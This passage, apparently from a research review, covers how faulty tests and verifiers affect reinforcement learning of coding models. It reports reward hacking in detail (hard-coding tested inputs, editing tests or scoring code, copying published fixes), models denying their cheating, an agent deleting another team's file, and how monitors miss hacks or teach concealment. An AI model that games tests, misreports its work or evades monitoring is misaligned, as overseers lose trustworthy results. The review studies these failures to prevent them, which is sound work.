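Reversing a whole group is also mild noise. It flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so if each group is reversed with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the clean one, or 60% of it at p = 0.2. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of individual programs instead of whole groups, a rate of just 10% lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, though this comes from only two runs. Reversing individual results can change which programs in a group look better than the others.

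Some models tolerate far fewer wrong rewards than others. Gupta and Joshi cite a mathematics study in which Qwen2.5-7B lost under four points with 40% of rewards reversed, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

### Why repeated errors don't average out

Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model attempted a task, and they note that their experiments don't model persistent blind spots. Weak tests do have such blind spots. For example, the three tests for the averaging function accept the first-and-last program every time.

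A wrong program that passes all three tests earns 1, the same as a correct program, however many samples the trainer draws. Both get the same advantage within a group, so training doesn't favor the correct one. If the wrong program is the only one in its group to pass, it gets all the positive advantage. If the verifier instead judged programs accurately but reversed 10% of results at random, the wrong program would earn 0.1 on average and the correct one 0.9, and more samples would make the difference clearer.

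False negatives can repeat in the same way. The pylint tests reject every patch that lacks `get_annotation`, so a model that always writes a correct patch without it will never earn the reward.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how repeated verifier errors affect a model. They used sums of decimal numbers, whose answers they could check perfectly, and built specific faults into the verifier. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps.

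| Fault in the verifier | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers written in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects every answer in English | A longer delay, then recovery |
| Accepts answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy stops rising early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops rising early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

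The models avoided the false negatives by changing their style. When the verifier rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language. This works only if the model can write a correct answer in another form that the verifier accepts.

The two keywords had different effects because they led to different behaviour. An answer that begins with "Certainly" usually continues with normal reasoning, so the model kept its ability to do arithmetic. Learning stopped once nearly every answer earned the reward. With "python", the models began to write Python-like code and then made up the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier.

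Egashira and colleagues also show that a verifier with a lower error rate can do more harm. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer led to worse results than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it passed fewer wrong answers at first. The one-sided errors apparently pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

A similar failure may have occurred in code when Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a judge, a language model that predicted whether a program would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's score on real tests peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score reached 0.871. Each result comes from a single run, and the two judges differed in more than their error rates.

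### An experiment with ordinary weak tests

Egashira and colleagues added errors themselves, while Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the errors already in a widely used dataset. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main comparisons and the criterion for harm before collecting the data.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks. In one version, the reward came from the original tests, about three per task. In the other, about 105 automatically generated tests per task from MBPP+ replaced them. Everything else was the same. Zhang trained each version for 400 steps with each of five random seeds, then repeated the procedure with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

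Zhang measured ability on 292 tasks that the models hadn't trained on: 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, which extends HumanEval. Zhang graded both versions with extra tests, which should favour the version that trained on such tests, if either. Zhang had decided in advance to count a gap of less than 1.5 points as harmless.

The gap was 0.20 points in favour of the extra tests, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75. The upper bound was also below 1.5 for the other two models.

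The original tests did reward wrong programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the main model that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The rest often failed because the extra tests were faulty. Those tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task doesn't allow, or required a convention that the description doesn't state. Zhang first estimated 69%, but lowered the figure as closer inspection cleared more programs. For the other two models, the shares of wrong programs were 45% and 63%.

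So the weak tests rewarded many wrong programs, but this barely reduced the model's average ability. The errors showed up mainly in the training scores, where the model trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the other model, with no matching advantage on new tasks.

Several measurements suggest that training didn't teach the model to exploit gaps in the tests, even though wrong code sometimes received all the positive advantage. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive. But the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests stayed flat from the first steps. On 9 of the 11 tasks where a particular wrong result kept earning rewards, that result was already at least as common among the untrained models' programs that passed only the original tests.

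The result probably differs from the keyword experiment's because Zhang's false positives had no trick in common. In the keyword experiment, the word "python" earned a reward on every problem, so one habit was enough. On the task that consistently produced the most of Zhang's false positives, all 55 truly wrong programs were different. To collect more of these rewards, a model would need to find a wrong program that passes each task's tests, which may be about as hard as writing a right one. Gupta and Joshi reach the same general conclusion from their 58 studies, that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

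### How far the small-scale result reaches

Zhang's result limits the average harm in one setting, but only loosely. Training raised the held-out pass rate by only about two points in total, and the experiment can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, roughly a third of that gain.

The average could also hide losses on particular kinds of task. On the 47 held-out MBPP tasks whose original tests were weak, the main model scored 1.60 points higher after training on the extra tests, while the deepseek model scored 1.39 points lower. Neither figure is reliable, and five tasks accounted for most of the main model's gain.

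Longer training didn't reveal a delayed effect. Zhang trained the two smaller models again for 800 steps, and the share of groups in which only wrong programs passed did not grow. The experiment was sensitive enough to detect a modest rise for the deepseek model, but for Llama it could easily have missed an increase of four percentage points over the whole run.

The effects of model size and task length remain untested. MBPP functions are a few lines long, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters has little capacity to work out what its tests check. An agent in a software project can read files, run commands and sometimes find the tests, so it has many more ways to discover a trick that works across tasks. Rajan's figures also suggest that stronger models find more gaps in the same tests. I therefore expect the null result to hold for short functions and accidental mistakes, but I would not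 rely on it for large agents.

### More tests, and tests that a model writes

The simplest fix is to generate more tests, which removed the inflated training reward in Zhang's experiment. A quick check before training can show which tasks to fix first. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. That count predicted which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Better tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have eliminated about half of the false positives, though for some of those 18, the extra tests needed fixing rather than the original ones.

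A generated test needs an expected output, which usually comes from running a reference solution. It also has to detect incorrect programs, so a test on an empty program's behaviour, or on an input that every attempt handles correctly, adds nothing to the reward.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to write both programs and tests, without reference solutions but with some trusted tests for each task. They used the trusted tests to sort the model's programs into correct and wrong ones. A new test that every correct program passes earns one point for each wrong program it catches. A new test that rejects any correct program loses one point for each wrong program it lets through.

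Suppose three of eight programs are correct and five are wrong. A test that accepts all three correct programs and rejects four of the wrong ones earns a reward of 4, while a trivial test that all eight pass earns 0. If the reward depended only on accepting correct programs, both tests would earn the same reward, and the model would learn to write trivial tests.

In *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and Lee (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-4B against each other. One is rewarded for writing tests that the other's programs fail, and the other for writing programs that pass. A reference solution first screens out invalid tests, since otherwise the test writer could earn rewards with tests that expect wrong answers. The program writer performed about as well as the same model trained on the dataset's own tests.

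Finding a test that breaks a nearly correct program can be too hard for a small model at first. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore began by rewarding any new test that agreed with the reference solution, and later also required the test to catch a specific wrong program. Their 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on the contest problems in TACO rose from 14.4% to 24.1%, compared with 18.9% after supervised fine-tuning on similar material. When the model also used its own tests to choose among 16 programs, it solved 35.4% of the problems.

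These results are only limited evidence that generated tests can repair rewards. Xu and colleagues scored the programs only with the dataset's tests, so the improvement in pass@1 came from practice at writing tests or from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from a better reward. Wang and colleagues also use trusted tests to reward programs in their main method, although they report competitive results from a separate run that used generated tests. Lee and colleagues give the clearest evidence that generated tests can replace existing ones, but they needed a reference solution for every task. None of these methods helps when the reference solution is based on a misreading of the task.

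### Repairing repository tests

Tests for a whole software project are harder to write. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that ran to a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference solution. These 65 tests had wrong import paths, repeated arguments, or checks that contradicted the documented behaviour. If used in a training reward, each would have marked a correct fix as a failure.

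A language model didn't reliably judge whether new tests would block wrong patches. It predicted 92 times that a test would. Running the tests could settle 61 of these predictions, and only 31 were right. In one run, the model classified seven tasks as repaired, but only one was. The solution is to run every new test on both the reference and the wrong patch, and keep it only if the reference passes and the wrong patch fails. With this check, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data.

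This check, like the before-and-after check on new repository tasks, doesn't protect against false negatives. The pylint test that requires `get_annotation` would pass it. To find such faults, a developer would need several correct patches that differ from the reference. Rajan cites a benchmark, SWEPatchTest, in which only 9.2% of model-written test suites both accepted the correct patches and rejected the wrong ones.

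Tests can still accept wrong patches after extensive manual repair. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks for a second version. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from that version, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 23 of them with a wrong patch.

### Removing tasks whose tests don't match

A developer with plenty of tasks can also discard the bad ones. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent the Qwen Team built for this purpose. The agent reads the instructions, explores the project, runs commands and studies the tests. It then judges whether the instructions are clear enough and whether the tests check what the instructions require.

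Some of the team's examples have blatant faults. Some instructions are only a few words long or refer to a private Slack discussion. Some tests check a feature unrelated to the task or require an output that contains the original programmer's spelling mistake.

The best version of the agent got an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 81% against human labels when judging whether tests match instructions. It scored about 91% when judging whether instructions are clear. The first judgement is harder because the agent has to work out what the tests actually cover. Showing it the reference patch helped with this, but could also lead it to accept tests that require details specific to that patch.

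The team's internal Qwen-Turbo model scored higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro when trained with the filter than without it, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified contain many of the faults that the filter is meant to remove, so their scores measure its benefit only roughly.

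## How do models pass tests without solving the task?

A model can pass tests without solving the task by storing the expected outputs, altering the tests, or finding an already published fix. Training on test results can make a rare shortcut common, because a shortcut that passes the tests earns the same reward as a real solution. In the newest comparison, cheating rates ranged from under 1% of runs for the best model to over 60% for the worst.

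### Mistakes and exploits

The program that averages only the first and last numbers passes all three tests for the averaging function because they happen to miss its mistake, and nothing in its code refers to the tests. Another program might compare its input with the three lists in the tests, return the stored answer if it finds a match, and return 0 for anything else. That program passes only because the model knew what the tests contained. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward by exploiting the tests or their surroundings, whether or not the model meant to deceive anybody.

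Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, list 54 kinds of exploit. The best-documented ones fall into three groups:

| Exploit | Is the finished program correct? | What can prevent or catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing the tested inputs | No, it fails on other inputs | Hidden tests |
| Altering the tests or the scoring program | Usually not | Scoring with a clean copy of both |
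| Finding the published fix | Usually | Blocking access, or checking the record of the session |

Better tests don't help against copied fixes, because a patch copied from a later version of the project usually works and should pass. But rewarding it trains the model to search and copy, and gives it little practice at fixing bugs. *The Verification Horizon* describes this as a false positive in behaviour, since the tests check only the final state of the project and not how the agent got there.

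### How a rare shortcut becomes a habit

Suppose honest attempts at a task pass 20% of the time, and 1% of the model's attempts use a shortcut that always passes. A trainer using rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps every shortcut but only a fifth of the honest attempts. If the model learns to match the filtered data and doesn't otherwise improve, the odds of a shortcut rise fivefold in each round:

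| Round | Attempts that use the shortcut | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 21% |
| 1 | 5% | 24% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% |
| 3 | 56% | 65% |
| 4 | 86% | 89% |

Judged by the pass rate alone, this would look like excellent progress.

GRPO has a similar effect. If one attempt in a group of eight takes the shortcut and the other seven fail, only the shortcut attempt gets a positive advantage. When a shortcut works on many tasks, the updates from those tasks all push the model in the same direction, unlike the updates from the accidental false positives in Zhang's experiment. The push from a task fades only once nearly every attempt at it passes.

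Training can reinforce a shortcut even if it is rare at the start. *DeepSeek-R1* used 512 attempts per update, so a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would turn up about once every two updates.

Training favors shortcuts less when tasks are easier. If honest attempts pass 80% of the time, the odds of a shortcut rise by a factor of only 1.25 per round. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in an environment where a program could replace the code that ran its tests, and found that adding easier problems reduced the hacking (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, 2026).

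### What demonstrations pass on

Likelihood training on reference solutions doesn't run the model's programs, so the model can't discover through it that a shortcut works. The model can still learn a shortcut by imitation. If a demonstration includes an agent editing a test, training raises the probability of that edit along with everything else in the session. Keeping only the sessions that passed their tests doesn't remove successful exploits, because those sessions pass too.

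In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers fine-tuned models to reward hack on tasks where cheating did little harm. The rate of successful hacking then rose from 28% to 78% on other tasks, where cheating would cause serious harm. The models had not just memorised particular exploits, although the tasks were all artificial and similar in structure, which makes this kind of transfer easier.

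Developers can also use imitation against hacking. In early experiments, MiMo, a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, tended to reward hack. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers turned these cases into training examples and added them in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

### Shortcuts in a training run

The Qwen Team used an automated review to find suspicious behaviour in Qwen-Turbo's sessions on its training tasks. The team had already closed some obvious leaks by removing later changes, which could reveal the fix, from the project histories and switching off network access for tasks that didn't need it.

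| Behaviour | Share of sessions | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100% | 59.99% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the evaluation software | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Shaping the patch to suit the evaluator | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
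| Looking up a fix outside the project | 7.03% | 61.69% |

Only the last two behaviours beat the average. The Qwen Team concludes that closing the known leaks reduced the advantage of the other five, but that an agent still gains by actively looking for the answer.

That may be right, but the pass rates can't show whether it is, because models probably take shortcuts more often on tasks they are failing. GRPO compares attempts at the same task. If honest attempts at a hard task pass 5% of the time, tampering that passes 41% of the time still gets a large advantage, even though 41% is well below the overall average.

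### Tasks that only cheating can pass

It is usually hard to tell from a pass whether a model cheated. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) addressed this by creating tasks that no program can pass while following the description. They changed the tests in existing tasks to contradict the description. For the averaging function, such a test might require the average of [5] to be 6. Another version kept the original test and added a contradictory one, so the average of [5] would have to be both 5 and 6. For tasks in software projects, they checked that both the original fix and an empty patch failed the altered tests.

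The models could read and edit the tests and had up to ten tries. They were instructed to give the description priority, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. Any pass therefore meant the model had broken its instructions.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software-project tasks with one altered test and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short contest problems with one altered test, it cheated on only 2.9%. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these rates don't describe current models.

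When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the contradictory project tasks, they edited the tests more than 79% of the time. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Some of their programs detected the test input, some interfered with how the test compared results, and some tracked earlier calls so that the same input could produce two different answers. Making the tests read-only prevents the edits but not these other methods.

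Repeated failure makes cheating somewhat more likely. When Zhong and colleagues allowed models several submissions instead of one, the average pass rate on the original project tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the contradictory tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

### Longer programs and hidden tests

A model can also satisfy the tests it sees while neglecting the rest of the specification. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run each task's visible tests, which check features one at a time, but not its hidden tests, which combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test might require all three in one query.

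The measure is the gap between the two pass rates, visible minus hidden. If an agent passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones, the gap is 38 points.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but the gap grew with the size of the program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. Giving agents more rounds of improvement didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

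Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", but much of it may not be hacking. Some agents did cheat, including one that wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised test inputs. In other runs, the agent built each feature separately and never made them work together, as you would expect from an honest agent that can't manage a large design. Weaker models had larger gaps, which also fits this explanation. The benchmark is good evidence that passing visible tests is a poor indication of whether a large program works, but it doesn't show how often agents cheat.

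### Looking for an answer that isn't there

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested frontier models on unseen problems in an environment where the answer couldn't leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer, mostly on the hardest problems. They searched the project's history for the fix, then the stored data behind that history, and then the whole file system for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. The models differed in how often they did this and how far they went.

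Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut during reinforcement learning, in environments that did leak the answer. This is plausible, since a habit from training would explain why the models searched even though it didn't help them here. But reading a project's history is also a normal part of debugging, and models could have learned it from human programmers. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the same model before and after training in leaky environments.

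Models can score considerably higher when the answer is available and they find it. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, ran models on public repository benchmarks with the usual setup and again with a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest setting, fell from 91.2% to 82.0% under the stricter setup. Newer models generally lost more than older ones, though GPT models lost relatively little. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro.

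Evidence from ordinary use is thinner. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined recorded coding sessions for severe overselling, in which an agent presents unfinished work as better than it is, and found rates of 1.8% in one collection and 0.1% in another. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, of which 6.0% concern reward hacking and 1.2% concern tampering with tests. The complaints are unverified, and these percentages don't measure how often either behavior occurs across sessions. Users would probably never complain about a copied fix that works.

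### The newest comparison between models

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker's reward hacking benchmark measures how often an agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. The first four figures below come from the tracker, and the others come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

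| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between scores mean little, because the range of uncertainty for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences are much more reliable, and they suggest that frequent cheating isn't an unavoidable result of current training methods, because the leading developers all rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The scores don't show what the developers of the models that cheat less did differently.

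Gray Swan also counts behavior other than exploiting tests. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files, and it deleted a large file that another team was using. The company sells private evaluations to AI developers, but Faisal says it pays for the public ones itself.

### Effects beyond the tests

The habit of exploiting tests can spread beyond coding tasks, which makes it more serious. Wong and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which this happened. In one, models went from simple hacks to more complex ones. In the other, a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and co-authors, models that had learned to reward hack became misaligned more broadly. Wong and colleagues also mention reward hacking as one suggested explanation for why OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

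Models that cheat can also be dishonest about it. All five frontier models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI systems, looked for a more general tendency behind such behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. To measure this, the researchers changed the model's belief and observed whether its behaviour changed too.

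They made two copies of a model and trained them on invented articles and papers. For the first copy, the documents said that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. For the second copy, the documents said the reverse. The grader gap is

(rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second copy).

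If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is +50 percentage points, which means the model follows the grader over the developer. A negative gap would mean the reverse. If the model wrote more comprehensions merely because the documents mentioned them, both copies would do so, and the gap would be near zero.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed close to zero throughout. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders, not to authority in general.

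In a later test of honesty, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. Late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or task completion, though this belief had made little difference early in training. A good score on an honesty test may therefore show only that the model expects a reward for honesty.

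These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the results don't describe the model that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also note that reward hacking doesn't require reward-seeking. A model may have a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, that involves no reasoning about the grader. Another group had trained two models to hack, and the training affected their grader gaps differently. The gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b but changed much less for Kimi K2.5.

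### Is it really cheating?

Qwen3-4B began to hack tests through ordinary GRPO in Wong and colleagues' environments, without any prompt or fine-tuning to encourage it, even though a hack earned no more than a correct solution. Some earlier experiments had used prompts or fine-tuning to start the hacking, which led to the objection that researchers often produce the behaviour they report. The same objection applies to ImpossibleBench because it leaves no honest way to pass, but OpenAI's audits found many real benchmark tasks whose tests reject correct work.

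A second objection is that nobody told the model what it was allowed to do. An engineer who finds that somebody has already fixed a bug would normally use the fix, and many users would want an agent to do the same. Some models' explanations of their exploits seem to follow similar reasoning. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by a research institute that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, cites a finding that 72% of hacking episodes include an explicit rationale, which often presents the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

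The wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, but ambiguity explains only some of the cheating. ImpossibleBench gave models contest problems whose tests contradicted the description, so no function could satisfy both. Under the loosest prompt, which asked for a function that follows the description and passes all the tests, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the problems. Special-casing the tests could count as an attempt to obey that prompt, but both models still cheated on more than 85% when a second prompt asked them only to follow the description. The strictest prompt, which told them to stop and report faulty tests, reduced the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

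NIST (2025), the US standards agency, argues that the model's intent doesn't matter when measuring ability. If a solution violates the test designer's intent, the score may not measure what it should. The same argument applies to training. A copied fix may be what a user wants, but rewarding it won't teach a model to repair a bug that nobody has fixed before.

### Hiding the tests and sealing the environment

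Hidden tests work well against exploits that depend on seeing them. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks because they could no longer check their work. Making the tests visible but read-only restored the lost performance and stopped the models from editing them, though the models could still special-case them. In training, a developer can let the agent see some tests and keep others for the reward. Either way, the verifier should use its own copy of the tests so that the agent's edits have no effect.

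Hidden tests are less useful for detecting hacks. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared ways of spotting hacks in contest problems and found that a language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, while hidden tests added very little. A hack can pass the hidden tests too, and a genuine attempt can fail them.

Sealing the environment means removing everything the agent could use to recover the answer, which is harder than it sounds. *MiMo-V2.6* explains that building a project with the reference patch applied can leave behind files that reveal the solution. In another case, an agent working on the plotting library Matplotlib downloaded a newer file that already contained the fix. The MiMo developers therefore added adversarial screening, a deliberate search for exploits. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the screening found many exploits that they had not seen in training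 and that their existing clean-up did not cover.

Another approach is to let the model flag a task for a human instead of cheating, which ends the task. When Zhong and colleagues gave models this option on the contradictory project tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Performance on the original tasks dropped only slightly. The option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

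Warnings also help, but not reliably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks, and cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% as the instructions became stricter. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and the instructions made four models cheat more often. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own infrastructure.

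### Monitoring sessions during training

A copied fix passes any fair test, so the Qwen Team also examines how the agent produced its patch. During reinforcement learning, software records the agent's commands, network access, use of the project's history, and the files it opens and edits. A monitor compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original pull request or opening a page that shows the merged fix. If a session matches a high-risk pattern, the trainer penalizes the tokens involved.

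The list has to change during training, because a model that can no longer use one shortcut may find another. After each stretch of training, the team samples new sessions, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. An AI agent reviews them for new kinds of shortcut, and the team adds the recurring ones to the list.

The team used SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro to compare Qwen-Turbo trained with and without the monitor. A pass counts as "hacked" if it triggers the monitor and "clean" if it doesn't.

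| Average of three benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Hacked passes | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Clean passes | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the two above it. The monitor lowered the overall pass rate, the usual measure, by almost eight points, so a developer who looked only at that rate would have chosen the unmonitored model, which cheats. The unmonitored model's clean pass rate also fell sharply late in training, even though its overall pass rate could stay high.

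The 20-point rise in clean passes probably overstates the gain in ability. If the unmonitored model copied a fix for a bug it could have repaired itself, the session counts as hacked, so some of the rise may come from skills the model already had. The same monitor also supplied both the penalty and the measurement, so a shortcut missing from its list would count as a clean pass. A check by people, or by a monitor not used in training, would make the result more convincing. Still, if most of its clean passes are genuine, the monitored model is clearly more useful on new bugs, where there is no published fix to copy.

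Penalising what a monitor sees can also teach a model to conceal its cheating, as Wong and colleagues found.

Monitors miss a lot of cheating, especially in long sessions. In ImpossibleBench, language models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on software projects. Deshpande and colleagues tested detectors on 517 coding sessions, most of them several pages of exchanges between a user and an agent. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each session alone and 63% when it could compare several. The sessions were synthetic, although engineers had checked them. GRPO already produces several attempts at each task, so a monitor used in training could compare them without extra sampling.
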